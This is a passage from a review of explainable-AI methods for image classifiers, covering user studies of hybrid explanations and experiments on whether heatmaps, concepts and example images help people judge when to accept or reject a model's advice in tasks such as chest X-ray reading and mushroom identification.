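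Some parts of a hybrid explanation, such as ConEx's list of concepts, don't depend on the classifier's weights. A randomised network would start with the same list, including "yellow beak", and only the maps and scores could show that it had learned nothing about beaks. Reporting the effect of randomisation on each part separately would show users which parts carry information about the model.

A swap test would check whether the parts of an explanation describe the same prediction. The tester takes two photographs of flickers, keeps the heatmap of the first, and replaces its concept names or reference images with those of the second. If people or a separate model can't tell the original combination from the swapped one, the concept names or reference images may describe flickers in general but reveal little about this prediction. Swapping between a flicker and a fire engine would make the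 test too easy, because anyone who recognises the objects could spot the mismatch without understanding the model.

Grobrügge and colleagues' region-matching task and the comparison of correct and wrong concept names in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* are both close to a swap test. They test whether two parts of an explanation match, but matching parts can still misrepresent the model. For example, a heatmap on a beak matches pictures of beaks even if the network identified the bird by its feet. A swap test therefore needs to be paired with a planted shortcut or a change to the image.

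## Whether combined explanations help people understand a model

Planted shortcuts and swap tests can show whether an explanation matches the model, but people may still misread an explanation that passes them. Suppose someone studies CRP's explanation of the flicker. She may recognise that one of the channels responds to red spots, predict that painting over the red stripe would lower the flicker score, or feel that she understands the model, but none of these guarantees the others. The example images could make the "red spot" concept obvious to her while she badly overestimates how much it affected the score, and she could feel that she understands the model after misreading the whole explanation.

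Correctly predicting a model's behaviour is the best evidence that a person understands it. The CRP user study comes closest to testing this. Studies of other hybrid methods mostly measure whether people recognise concepts or how they rate the explanations.

### Did the border matter?

Achtibat and colleagues ran their experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2022. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. For one copy, they put a thick black border around the training images of only 30 classes, so the border helped the network identify those classes. For the other copy, they put the border around every image, so it gave no clue to the class. All the test images had the border. In the examples they chose, cropping off the border lowered the first network's class score by 31% on average and the second's by 0.3%.

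The study had 125 participants, who did not need any knowledge of AI, in five groups of 25. Each group saw explanations from a different method. Each participant saw 14 images, seven for each network. For every image, they answered whether the border had affected the prediction, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation from 0 to 9. Four groups saw one heatmap per image. The CRP group saw the four most relevant channels of one layer, each with a heatmap, a masked copy of the image, a set of reference images and a suggested name.

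The table shows the results, with the ratings converted to percentages. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

The CRP group recognised the border's effect in 89.1% of the cases where it had affected the prediction, and correctly ruled out an effect in 72.6% of the cases where it had not. The corresponding figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients. CRP's lead in overall accuracy was statistically significant against every other method. The question was also a good test because the right answer depended on how cropping the border changed the network's score, not on how plausible the explanation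 looked.

Every group found it easier to detect the border's influence than to rule it out, partly because LRP and Grad-CAM heatmaps occasionally highlighted the border heavily for the network that ignored it. False alarms would matter more in practice than in the study, where half the images came from the network that relied on the border. If a shortcut affected only 10 of 100 predictions and people performed as they did in the study, CRP would still be clearly better than Grad-CAM, but most of its users' alarms would be false. CRP users would flag about 34 predictions, 9 of them correctly, while Grad-CAM users would flag about 50, 7 or 8 of them correctly.

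### Which part of the explanation helped?

The comparison with LRP is the most informative because CRP splits an LRP heatmap into channels. The share of correct answers was 56.6% with LRP and 80.9% with CRP. But the CRP group received the separate heatmaps, the masked images, the reference images and the names together, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

The names, which came from MILAN and the researchers' own edits, are a particular concern. If a name mentioned a border or a frame, a participant could have answered the question without looking at the heatmaps or the reference images.

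A follow-up experiment could test the parts separately by giving them to different groups. The table shows three invented outcomes, as percentages of correct answers.

| What the group sees | Names do the work | Reference images do the work | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Concept heatmaps and names | 80 | 59 | 62 |
| Concept heatmaps and reference images | 59 | 80 | 62 |
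| All parts | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The published experiment covers only the first and last rows, which are the same in every column. In the first outcome, one could drop the reference images and give people much less to look at. In the last outcome, dropping either part would ruin the explanation.

The task was also easier than finding an unknown shortcut because, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, participants knew they were looking for a black border. Knowing what to look for mattered a great deal in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog classifiers.

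A black border is also unusually easy to recognise in a row of reference images. Other CRP explanations puzzled even the researchers. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five leading channels had heatmaps on its face, and the researchers thought three of these might respond to the fur texture, the eye or both. Non-experts would probably do worse on a question about the koala's eye than they did on the question about the border.

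### Confidence and clarity

The Integrated Gradients group was the most confident, although it did barely better than guessing. It was less than one point more confident than the CRP group, which is well within the margin of error. The comparison with the Grad-CAM group is more informative, since that group was 12 points more accurate and 6.5 points less confident than the Integrated Gradients group.

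Participants generally gave fewer correct answers with the methods they found clearer (rank correlation −0.9), though five methods are too few to establish a general rule. They rated LRP and Integrated Gradients the clearest but gave the fewest correct answers with them, and they gave the most correct answers with CRP, which they rated the least clear. LRP and Integrated Gradients may seem clear because their maps are finely detailed and viewers can often make out the object, even if the maps leave them unsure about the border.

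These are group averages, so they don't show whether individuals were more confident about the images they judged correctly. In the cab-caption experiment, they generally were not. A confidence rating of 7 out of 9 also isn't a probability of being right, so the similarity between the CRP group's confidence (76.1%) and its accuracy (80.9%) doesn't show that these participants knew how reliable they were.

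Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP may have seemed less clear because it gave participants more information to process. But it showed only four channels, a small fraction of those that contribute to a typical prediction. Showing all of them would make the explanation more complete, but few people would read it. Showing four works well if one of them represents the shortcut, but otherwise the explanation leaves the shortcut out entirely.

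### Matching a highlighted region to a concept

The user study for ConEx tested whether people recognise its concepts. Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people a region-matching task like the one for HU-MCD, with five concepts of the same class to choose from. The participants also marked which concepts they could recognise and described each of these in one or two words. Each person saw examples from ConEx, ACE and MCD.

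A program converted the descriptions into word vectors and measured their cosine similarity. Ideally, different people give similar descriptions of the same concept and dissimilar descriptions of different concepts.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
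| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on all four measures. Participants thought they recognised more of MCD's concepts than of ACE's, but they correctly matched far fewer of MCD's. Asking people whether they recognise a concept is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can match it.

The 72.1% score is hard to interpret on its own because participants could select up to three of the five candidates. If an answer counts as correct whenever it includes the right concept, someone who picks three at random would be correct 60% of the time. Scores from different studies aren't comparable either. ACE did much better in this study than in Grobrügge and colleagues' study, so ConEx's score doesn't show that it is better than HU-MCD.

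The experiment shows that ConEx's concepts are easier to match than those of two other concept methods. It does not show that combining concepts with saliency maps helps, because no group saw only saliency maps. Participants also did not need to understand the network to match the pictures.

In a separate part of the study, participants rated ConEx's concept lists for ten classes on a 10-point scale. The lists scored 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. The study has no ratings of another method for comparison. The scores also provide little evidence about the network, since a language model proposed the concepts.

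### Adding highlighted regions to example images

The experiment on FaCT comes closer to measuring what one part of a combined explanation adds to another. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took 100 concepts from an early layer of the network and 100 from a late one. For each concept, they prepared two displays of the ten images that activated it most, one with only the images and one that also highlighted the region of each image that had activated the concept. Thirty-eight volunteers completed the survey, rating how interpretable and consistent the concepts were from 1 to 5. None of them saw both displays of the same concept.

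Highlighting raised the ratings on average, especially for concepts from the early layer, where the paper reports a gain of about half a point. The rating rose by 3 points for one concept that responded to backgrounds and by 2.5 for one that responded to upward-facing curves. Early layers probably benefit more because ten photographs that share a small curve may have nothing else in common, so without highlighting, the viewer doesn't know where to look. A concept from a late layer, such as a baby's face, is easier to spot in the whole photograph.

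However, the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper's plotted comparison includes only concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without highlighting. With 38 people divided among ten groups, each display received only about four ratings, so the averages must have varied a lot by chance.

Regression to the mean could explain some of the half-point gain. Suppose many concepts would average 3 if enough people rated them, but small groups give them averages from 2.5 to 3.5. If the researchers select the concepts that got 2.5 and show them to another group, the average will rise to about 3, even if the display is the same. This effect is less likely to explain a rise of 3 points on a 5-point scale, but the examples that rose that much had the largest increases in the study. Comparing the ratings of all 200 concepts would avoid the problem.

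A higher rating also doesn't always mean better understanding. In their instructions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave an example in which the images first seem to share the colour black, but the highlighting rules this out by leaving out parts of the black areas. A participant who corrected this mistake might then rate the concept as less interpretable, so the highlighting would be counted as making the concept less interpretable even though it had improved her understanding.

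The ratings seem to depend largely on visual similarity. For late-layer concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking with their own DINOv2 measure of how similar the highlighted regions are. The correlation was positive for all 38 participants and above 0.7 for 20 of them. This supports using the automatic measure when a human study would be too expensive. But neither the measure nor the ratings depend on how much a concept contributed to any prediction.

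A better measure would be to show participants new photographs and ask which would activate the concept. Someone who wrongly believed the concept was "black" would choose the wrong photographs, and researchers could see whether highlighting prevented this mistake.

### Merging the parts into a sketch

Highlighting gives the viewer more to look at. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) instead merges concepts and their locations into a single line drawing, mainly to explain predictions about facial expressions.

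A concept bottleneck model first predicts facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and uses them to predict the expression. Grad-CAM then produces a heatmap for each movement. SketchXplain adds these heatmaps together, giving more weight to movements that mattered more to the prediction. Another program turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the combined heatmap fades the less important lines. The method places curved strokes along the lines that remain, then adjusts them over 1,000 steps to minimise

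L = −cos(s, x) − 0.1 cos(s, y) + 0.01 κ.

Here s, x and y are the vectors that CLIP produces for the sketch, the photograph and the predicted label, and cos is cosine similarity. The last term, κ, penalises sharp curves. The strokes therefore move towards a smooth drawing that resembles both the face and the predicted expression. For the last 30% of the steps, the method drops the label term so that finer details can emerge.

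In the main experiment, 176 people each viewed 72 pictures for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, with random lines before and after each picture. They then chose one of six expressions and up to three facial movements. The pictures were photographs, saliency maps, photographs masked by a saliency map, simple outlines of the face, SketchXplain's drawings, and drawings by CLIPasso, an older sketching program that doesn't use concepts.

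When participants had 33 milliseconds to look, they identified the model's predicted expression more often from the outlines and SketchXplain's drawings than from the photographs. With more time, they did best with the photographs, and they identified more of the relevant facial movements from SketchXplain's drawings than from anything except the original photographs.

The saliency maps did worst, partly because participants saw them without the photograph underneath. People don't normally use saliency maps this way, and it is hard to tell much about a face from a shapeless blob. The photographs masked by a saliency map are a fairer comparison, and SketchXplain conveyed the facial movements better than these did.

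The outlines, which contained no information about what the model had used, also beat the photographs at 33 milliseconds, so the advantage at that speed may come from the simplicity of a line drawing. CLIPasso used the same number of strokes as SketchXplain but conveyed both the expressions and the facial movements less well. This suggests that the concepts helped, although SketchXplain also started from more detailed lines.

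None of this tests whether people can predict what the model will do. Zhang and colleagues asked participants which expression the picture conveyed, not which one the model would predict. The formula also pulls each sketch towards the predicted label. If the model mistook a neutral face for a sad one, the sketch might make the face look sadder. Participants would then be more likely to give the same answer as the model, without knowing why it had made the mistake.

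Zhang and colleagues accept that the sketches are rationalisations, because the drawing steps lie outside the classifier and don't trace its internal calculations. A stroke beside the mouth therefore isn't proof that the classifier used the mouth. Merging everything into one drawing also makes it harder to check whether it did, because the viewer can't see which stroke came from which concept.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people about the pictures of faces. One participant noticed facial lines in a sketch that they had missed in the photograph. The fainter strokes, which were meant to mark less important features, distracted another participant.

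In a second set of interviews, 10 people without clinical training looked at skin lesions with the explanations drawn over the photographs. Some found that the sketches helped them judge whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border, which are warning signs of melanoma. But one found the lines more complex than a simple outline and slower to understand. More worryingly, the masked photographs turned part of the lesion grey, and one participant reported that this misleadingly suggested an uneven colour, which is another warning sign. The paper's abstract states that SketchXplain better supported diagnosis by lay people, but these interviews show only that some participants found it helpful.

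### Showing details on request

Another way to reduce information overload is to hide some of the explanation until the user asks for it. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tested this with 24 people who had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. They made mock-ups of heatmaps, concept explanations and prototype explanations for pictures of birds. Participants saw one kind of explanation at a time, in four versions:

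- Static: the explanation did not change.
- Filter: a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- Hover: pointing at part of the explanation brought up a label or a location.
- Edit: menus changed features of the bird, such as the colour of its wing, and updated the prediction and the explanation.

Each participant used all 12 combinations, each with a different bird, to identify the most and least important parts of the bird.

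The hover version is effectively a small hybrid explanation, because it gave participants both a name and a location. Pointing at a heatmap or a prototype showed the name of the nearest body part, and pointing at a concept showed a dot at its location in the image. This makes the study a fairly direct comparison of single and combined explanations.

Participants rated the hover version easiest for connecting pixels with their meaning and preferred it to the static and editable versions. In interviews, 18 of the 24 participants commented favourably on it. One said it contained more information than the static version but didn't feel as if it did.

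However, the labels described the bird rather than what the model had detected in it. If a heatmap highlighted a red wing, hovering over it would bring up "wing" whether the network had responded to the wing's shape or its colour. CRP's reference images are meant to resolve this ambiguity. A label may even make it worse, because the user then has less reason to wonder what else the network could have detected.

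Participants rated the version with the filter slider as containing more information than the static one, but half of them said it made the explanations less overwhelming because they could control how much they saw. Some started with everything and removed details, while others started with little and added more.

The editable version caused the most difficulty. It had six menus with two options each, which made 64 possible birds. Half the participants found this overwhelming, and 11 struggled to work out which change had caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next. This sensible strategy covers at most 7 of the 64 birds, including the original, so it would miss a case where a red wing matters only if the head is also red.

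Editing also helped some participants correct misunderstandings, although people found the version with editing the most tiring. The static concept explanation crossed out concepts that were not in the image, which confused many participants. Six of them edited the bird, watched how the bars and crossed-out names changed, and reached a more accurate interpretation.

Panigrahi and colleagues found no significant differences between the four versions in participants' ratings of how well they understood the model. With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The explanations were also mock-ups, so participants' understanding could not be checked against the behaviour of a real model. The study does show that people find an explanation easier to use when the missing name or location is available on request.

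With a real model, the editing menus could measure understanding better than these ratings do. Researchers could ask participants to predict how each edit would change the class score before they see the result. If people who had both heatmaps and names predicted more accurately than people who had only heatmaps, this would be good evidence that the combination helped them understand the model.

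## Whether explanations help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice

The CRP user study asked people whether a border had affected the network, not whether they would have followed the network's advice. Understanding a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding well. A user of a mushroom app may correctly work out that it relied on the colour of the cap, but still not know whether to believe it because she can't tell a death cap from an edible parasol mushroom. If the app is right 90% of the time, another user who understands nothing about it can be right just as often by accepting every answer.

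Appropriate reliance means accepting advice that is right and correcting advice that is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, call the failure to accept right advice underreliance and the failure to correct wrong advice overreliance. To see whether the advice changed anything, researchers also need to know what the person thought before she saw it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

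| First judgement | Advice | She keeps her judgement | She switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If her first judgement already agrees with the advice, her final decision doesn't reveal whether she relied on it.

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people accept more advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose people accept 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, and an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. If 90 of 100 pieces of advice are right, correct decisions rise from 76 to 84. If only 30 are right, they fall from 52 to 48. In both cases people are no better at telling right advice from wrong, so a study needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

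### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

A randomised experiment in 2022 included 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray for the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two images similar. Three radiologists carefully prepared these explanations by hand, so the results may overstate what a real method would achieve.

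When the advice was right, the physicians' diagnoses were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images, a significant difference. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images. That difference was not significant, but the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. It had only 429 readings with wrong advice. If we treat these as independent, the data are compatible with boxes being anywhere from about 6 percentage points better to 11 points worse than comparison images.

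When the advice was right, the largest gap between explanation types was for a rib fracture, which physicians diagnosed correctly 64% of the time with a box and 46% with a comparison image. The comparison image showed another patient's fracture, so it didn't show where to look in the current patient's image.

The table shows what the overall figures imply for systems that are right more or less often.

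| Share of advice that is right | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

Boxes reduce total errors whenever more than a quarter of the advice is right. Even if they raised the error rate by 11 points when the advice is wrong, they would reduce total errors when more than roughly 60% of the advice is right. However, some errors may be more serious than others. When 75% of the advice is right, boxes prevent about 5.6 errors per 100 cases where the advice is right and add about 0.6 where it is wrong, so the benefit would disappear if the added errors were nine times as harmful as the prevented ones. The calculation also assumes that physicians would treat a system that is usually wrong the same way as one that is usually right, which is doubtful.

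Physicians spent about 19 seconds on right advice when it came with boxes and 23 when it came with comparison images, and the gap was about the same for wrong advice. The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with or departed from the advice. Physicians agreed faster when shown boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking them would not have revealed its influence.

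No group saw both a box and a comparison image, so the experiment can't show whether combining them helps. It also can't show that either kind of explanation is better than none, because no group saw the advice without an explanation.

### Picking mushrooms with a heatmap and similar images

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of explanation together in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*. In a virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, with the help of an app that suggested the species. Some saw only the app's predictions, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and nearest-neighbour images. Half of each group also received a short lesson on how the app worked. Participants who saw explanations made more correct decisions and showed more appropriate levels of trust, but the lesson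 made no difference.

The team repeated the experiment at an arts festival in Austria, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, reports usable data from 328 visitors. As before, those who saw the explanations made more correct decisions, but some of the earlier results on trust did not replicate.

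This is good evidence that a heatmap with similar images can be better than advice alone. As the team acknowledges, it doesn't show whether the heatmap, the similar images or the combination was responsible. Many festival visitors found Grad-CAM hard to understand and said they had looked mostly at the similar images, which hints that the similar images helped more.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanations separately on 501 people. One group saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, another saw nearest neighbours, a third saw a new concept explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The concept explanation was a small hybrid, designed to improve on Grad-CAM by showing which mushroom features the heatmap highlighted as well as where it highlighted them. Overall, nearest neighbours alone improved decisions the most, including more than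 this hybrid did.

But nobody in this experiment saw similar images together with anything else. The heatmap in the first two experiments may have added to the benefit of the similar images, made no difference, or distracted people from the images.

All the explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt wrong advice or trust right advice. For example, a heatmap highlighting the background might make someone wonder whether the app had used the mushroom at all in its prediction. The team deliberately included both reassuring and worrying explanations. In everyday use, the benefit would depend on how often wrong advice comes with a worrying explanation.

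### When similar images help and when they mislead

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared heatmaps with similar images as explanations for labels on ordinary photographs. They asked 320 people to accept or reject a network's label, shown with its confidence score. Each person saw at most one kind of explanation. The similar images were the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. Another group saw a heatmap that outlined the main object and was made without using the classifier.

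| Explanation | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation (another heatmap) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps helped people no more than having no explanation, and about as much as outlines that contained no information about the network. People who saw neighbours did best on everyday images. They accepted right labels about as often as people who saw Grad-CAM (both 89%), so they did better because they rejected more wrong ones. For example, if the network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake obvious, because lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks.

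The same method often led people to accept wrong advice about dogs. When the network confuses two similar breeds, the neighbours look almost exactly like the dog in the photograph, and people who don't know the breeds take the resemblance as confirmation that the network is right.

The figures for dogs also depend heavily on the choice of images. The network had misclassified two thirds of them, and half of these were adversarial images, which contain tiny changes made to fool it. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match the original dataset, people shown similar images were 82.9% accurate, compared with 81.1% for the network alone. People shown heatmaps or only a confidence score did worse than the network. Similar images went from nearly the worst explanation to the best because the mix of right and wrong advice had changed.

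*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses human results from two tasks without images, which give some support for showing people similar examples. Nearest neighbours ranked first in both tasks, while saliency explanations ranked second in one and below the control condition in the other.

The physicians, in contrast, did better with boxes, probably partly because they already knew what pneumonia looks like, whereas most people need a photograph to know what a lorikeet looks like. The boxes also marked the relevant part of the X-ray, while computed heatmaps of everyday photographs often highlight the whole object whether the label is right or wrong. In addition, the comparison image was a typical case, not one of the closest matches. Neither study shows that one kind of explanation is generally better.

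### Saliency maps and examples in one experiment

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, asked people to choose which of two labels a network would give a photograph. Four groups of 40 people saw saliency maps, examples, both or neither. The examples were two training images from each class, chosen to teach a simulated learner to predict the network's labels. Some of the photographs were natural adversarial images, which are unedited pictures that people recognise easily but networks confidently misclassify.

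The table converts the coefficients of their statistical model into the percentage of correct predictions for a typical participant. Guessing would give 50%.

| Photograph | Neither | Saliency maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network wrong, adversarial | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Network wrong, ordinary | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Network right, ordinary | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

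Saliency maps and examples together did slightly worse than saliency maps alone in every row. If the two effects had added up in the statistical model, the combined figure for adversarial images would have been about 60%. The examples may have repeated what people had already learned from the maps or distracted people from the maps.

These participants were predicting the network's output, not deciding whether to follow it, so the experiment is evidence about understanding. With photographs of things everyone recognises, a person can reject a wrong label without any explanation. The result could differ for mushrooms that the user can't identify.

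Much the same team reported a larger experiment in Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Without explanations, people tended to assume that the network would give the same answer they would. They correctly predicted its answer 85.3% of the time when it was right but only 32.5% when it was wrong. With both saliency maps and helpful examples, the figures were 78.9% and 44.0%.

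Overall, correct predictions rose from 49.8% to 55.0%, but the network was wrong in two thirds of the trials. Based on the same figures, the explanation would reduce correct predictions for any network that is right more than about 64% of the time. For a network that is right 90% of the time, they would fall from 80% to 75%. An explanation that leads people to expect mistakes is most useful where mistakes are common, or where missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm.

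### Adding text to a heatmap

The closest test of how combining explanations affects reliance uses written explanations instead of example images. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays the advice came alone, and for the others it came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation or both. The written explanations described details such as the location and size of a finding. They resemble concept explanations because they name visible features, but the method doesn't match those names to units or directions inside the network.

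Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly among the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Adding a heatmap to the text therefore reduced overreliance, while adding text to the heatmap raised accuracy in these cases by only about one point.

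Three radiologists had also rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. This rating need not match the correctness of the advice, since a system can give a right diagnosis with a poor explanation or a wrong diagnosis with a mostly accurate one. When good explanations accompanied right advice and poor ones accompanied wrong advice, people did 4.5 points better with the combination than with the heatmap alone and 7.1 points better than with the text alone. When the pairing was reversed, people tended to do worse with the combination than with no explanation, although the drop of 3.9 points narrowly missed significance.

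The combination helped when flaws in the explanations were a reliable sign that the advice was wrong. A hospital can't show only those cases, because it would need to know the right diagnosis first. But it could check beforehand whether its system tends to produce visibly poor explanations when it makes mistakes.

Participants' preferences were a bad guide to which explanations helped them. On average they ranked text first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They also thought the system with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

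*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar weakness in written explanations of advice based on several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points when the system gave one overall recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice by data type. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, not a significant difference. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

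### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a choice. Checking takes effort, and people will often skip it if the explanation is as hard to work through as the task itself. A simplified version of their argument is that a person checks the advice when

(1 − p) × d × B > c,

where p is how likely she thinks the advice is to be right, d is the chance that checking would expose a mistake, B is the benefit of avoiding one, and c is the cost of checking. If she thinks the advice is right 80% of the time, checking would expose half the mistakes, and avoiding a mistake is worth 60 seconds of effort, then a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 6 seconds.

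In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice when the maze was hard, but made no difference when it was easy. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced this overreliance more, and paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

This would conflict with the physician experiment only if the boxes had made wrong advice easier to check, and they probably hadn't. The boxes were quicker to use but did not make physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. When an explanation traces a route through a maze, anyone can check it by following the line to see whether it hits a wall. A box on an X-ray shows where to look, but the physician still has to judge whether the shadow inside it is pneumonia.

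A box can also make the advice seem more trustworthy, which raises p and gives the physician less reason to check. The physician may then save time by checking less rather than by checking more easily. The experiments also differ in that Vasconcelos and colleagues compared explanations with advice alone, while the physician experiment compared two explanations. The physician experiment's estimate for wrong advice is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from boxes.

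The account also fits the results for similar images. Anyone can quickly tell a bee-eater from three lorikeets. Comparing two similar breeds of dog is just as quick, but d is close to zero for most people. An explanation's value therefore depends on how easily it exposes a mistake, and one that is easy to read may not do that. Adding a heatmap could help if it showed people which part of the similar images to compare, but it could also raise c, because they would have more to examine.

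### Results across medicine

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations were more likely to harm performance when the advice was wrong, because they persuaded people to accept it.

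The count is a reason not to assume that explanations automatically help, but it doesn't give an average effect. The review defines explanations broadly, so the 13 studies cover very different kinds. The studies may also differ in how much of the advice was wrong, and an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept advice will look helpful when most of the advice is right and harmful when most of it is wrong. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

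Measuring trust doesn't show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect and two found mixed results. In one of the mixed studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect ones, so the added trust was not an improvement. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice only when it deserves acceptance.

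### An experiment that would isolate the combination

A fuller version of the proposed follow-up to the CRP user study would have eight groups: one for each of saliency maps, concepts and examples alone, one for each combination of them, and one with no explanation. Everyone would receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice on the same images. The figures in this table are invented.

| Explanation shown with the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
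|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| Map | 84% | 42% |
| Concepts | 82% | 44% |
| Examples | 83% | 50% |
| Map and concepts | 86% | 52% |
| Map and examples | 87% | 52% |
| Concepts and examples | 85% | 54% |
| All three | 88% | 56% |

An experiment with only the first and last groups would show that the full explanation raises rejection of wrong advice by 16 points. The other groups show that examples alone would provide 10 of those points and adding the map to concepts and examples gains only 2.

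The interaction between two parts measures whether they do more together than their separate effects would predict:

interaction = both − first part − second part + none.

For the map and concepts, the interaction is 52 − 42 − 44 + 40 = 6 points, so each makes the other more useful. For the map and examples, it is 52 − 42 − 50 + 40 = 0, so their effects add up. A designer also needs to know whether the combination works better than the best single explanation. If it does, the explanations can be worth showing together even when their interaction is negative.

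The advice must be the same in every group. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave each group with AI support six right and four wrong predictions, but the predictions with written explanations came from a different model than those with heatmaps. Any difference between these groups could therefore reflect which mistakes each model made. The group without an explanation must also receive advice. The control condition in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* has no AI prediction, so, as the paper points out, comparisons with it measure the effect of the advice and the explanation together. A ninth group without advice would be useful for measuring how often people are right on their own.

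Participants should record a first judgement before they see the advice, so that researchers can distinguish overreliance from mistakes people would have made anyway. This may make participants more careful than usual, so every group that receives advice has to do it. Each person should probably see only one kind of explanation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen chose this design because switching between several kinds makes the task harder and the training more complicated.

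An outline of the main object could serve as a placebo heatmap because it contains no information about the model. If people did equally well with the placebo and the real heatmap, the real heatmap's benefit would not come from what it revealed about the model. Researchers could make similar placebos for concept and example-based explanations by using concept names or examples from a different prediction.

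The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. With eight equal groups, the margin of error for the interaction between two parts is twice as large as for the average effect of one part, so measuring the interaction as precisely would take four times as many participants. The experiment would also need enough cases with wrong advice. The physician experiment compared two explanations with 220 participants, and it was still unclear which was better when the advice was wrong.
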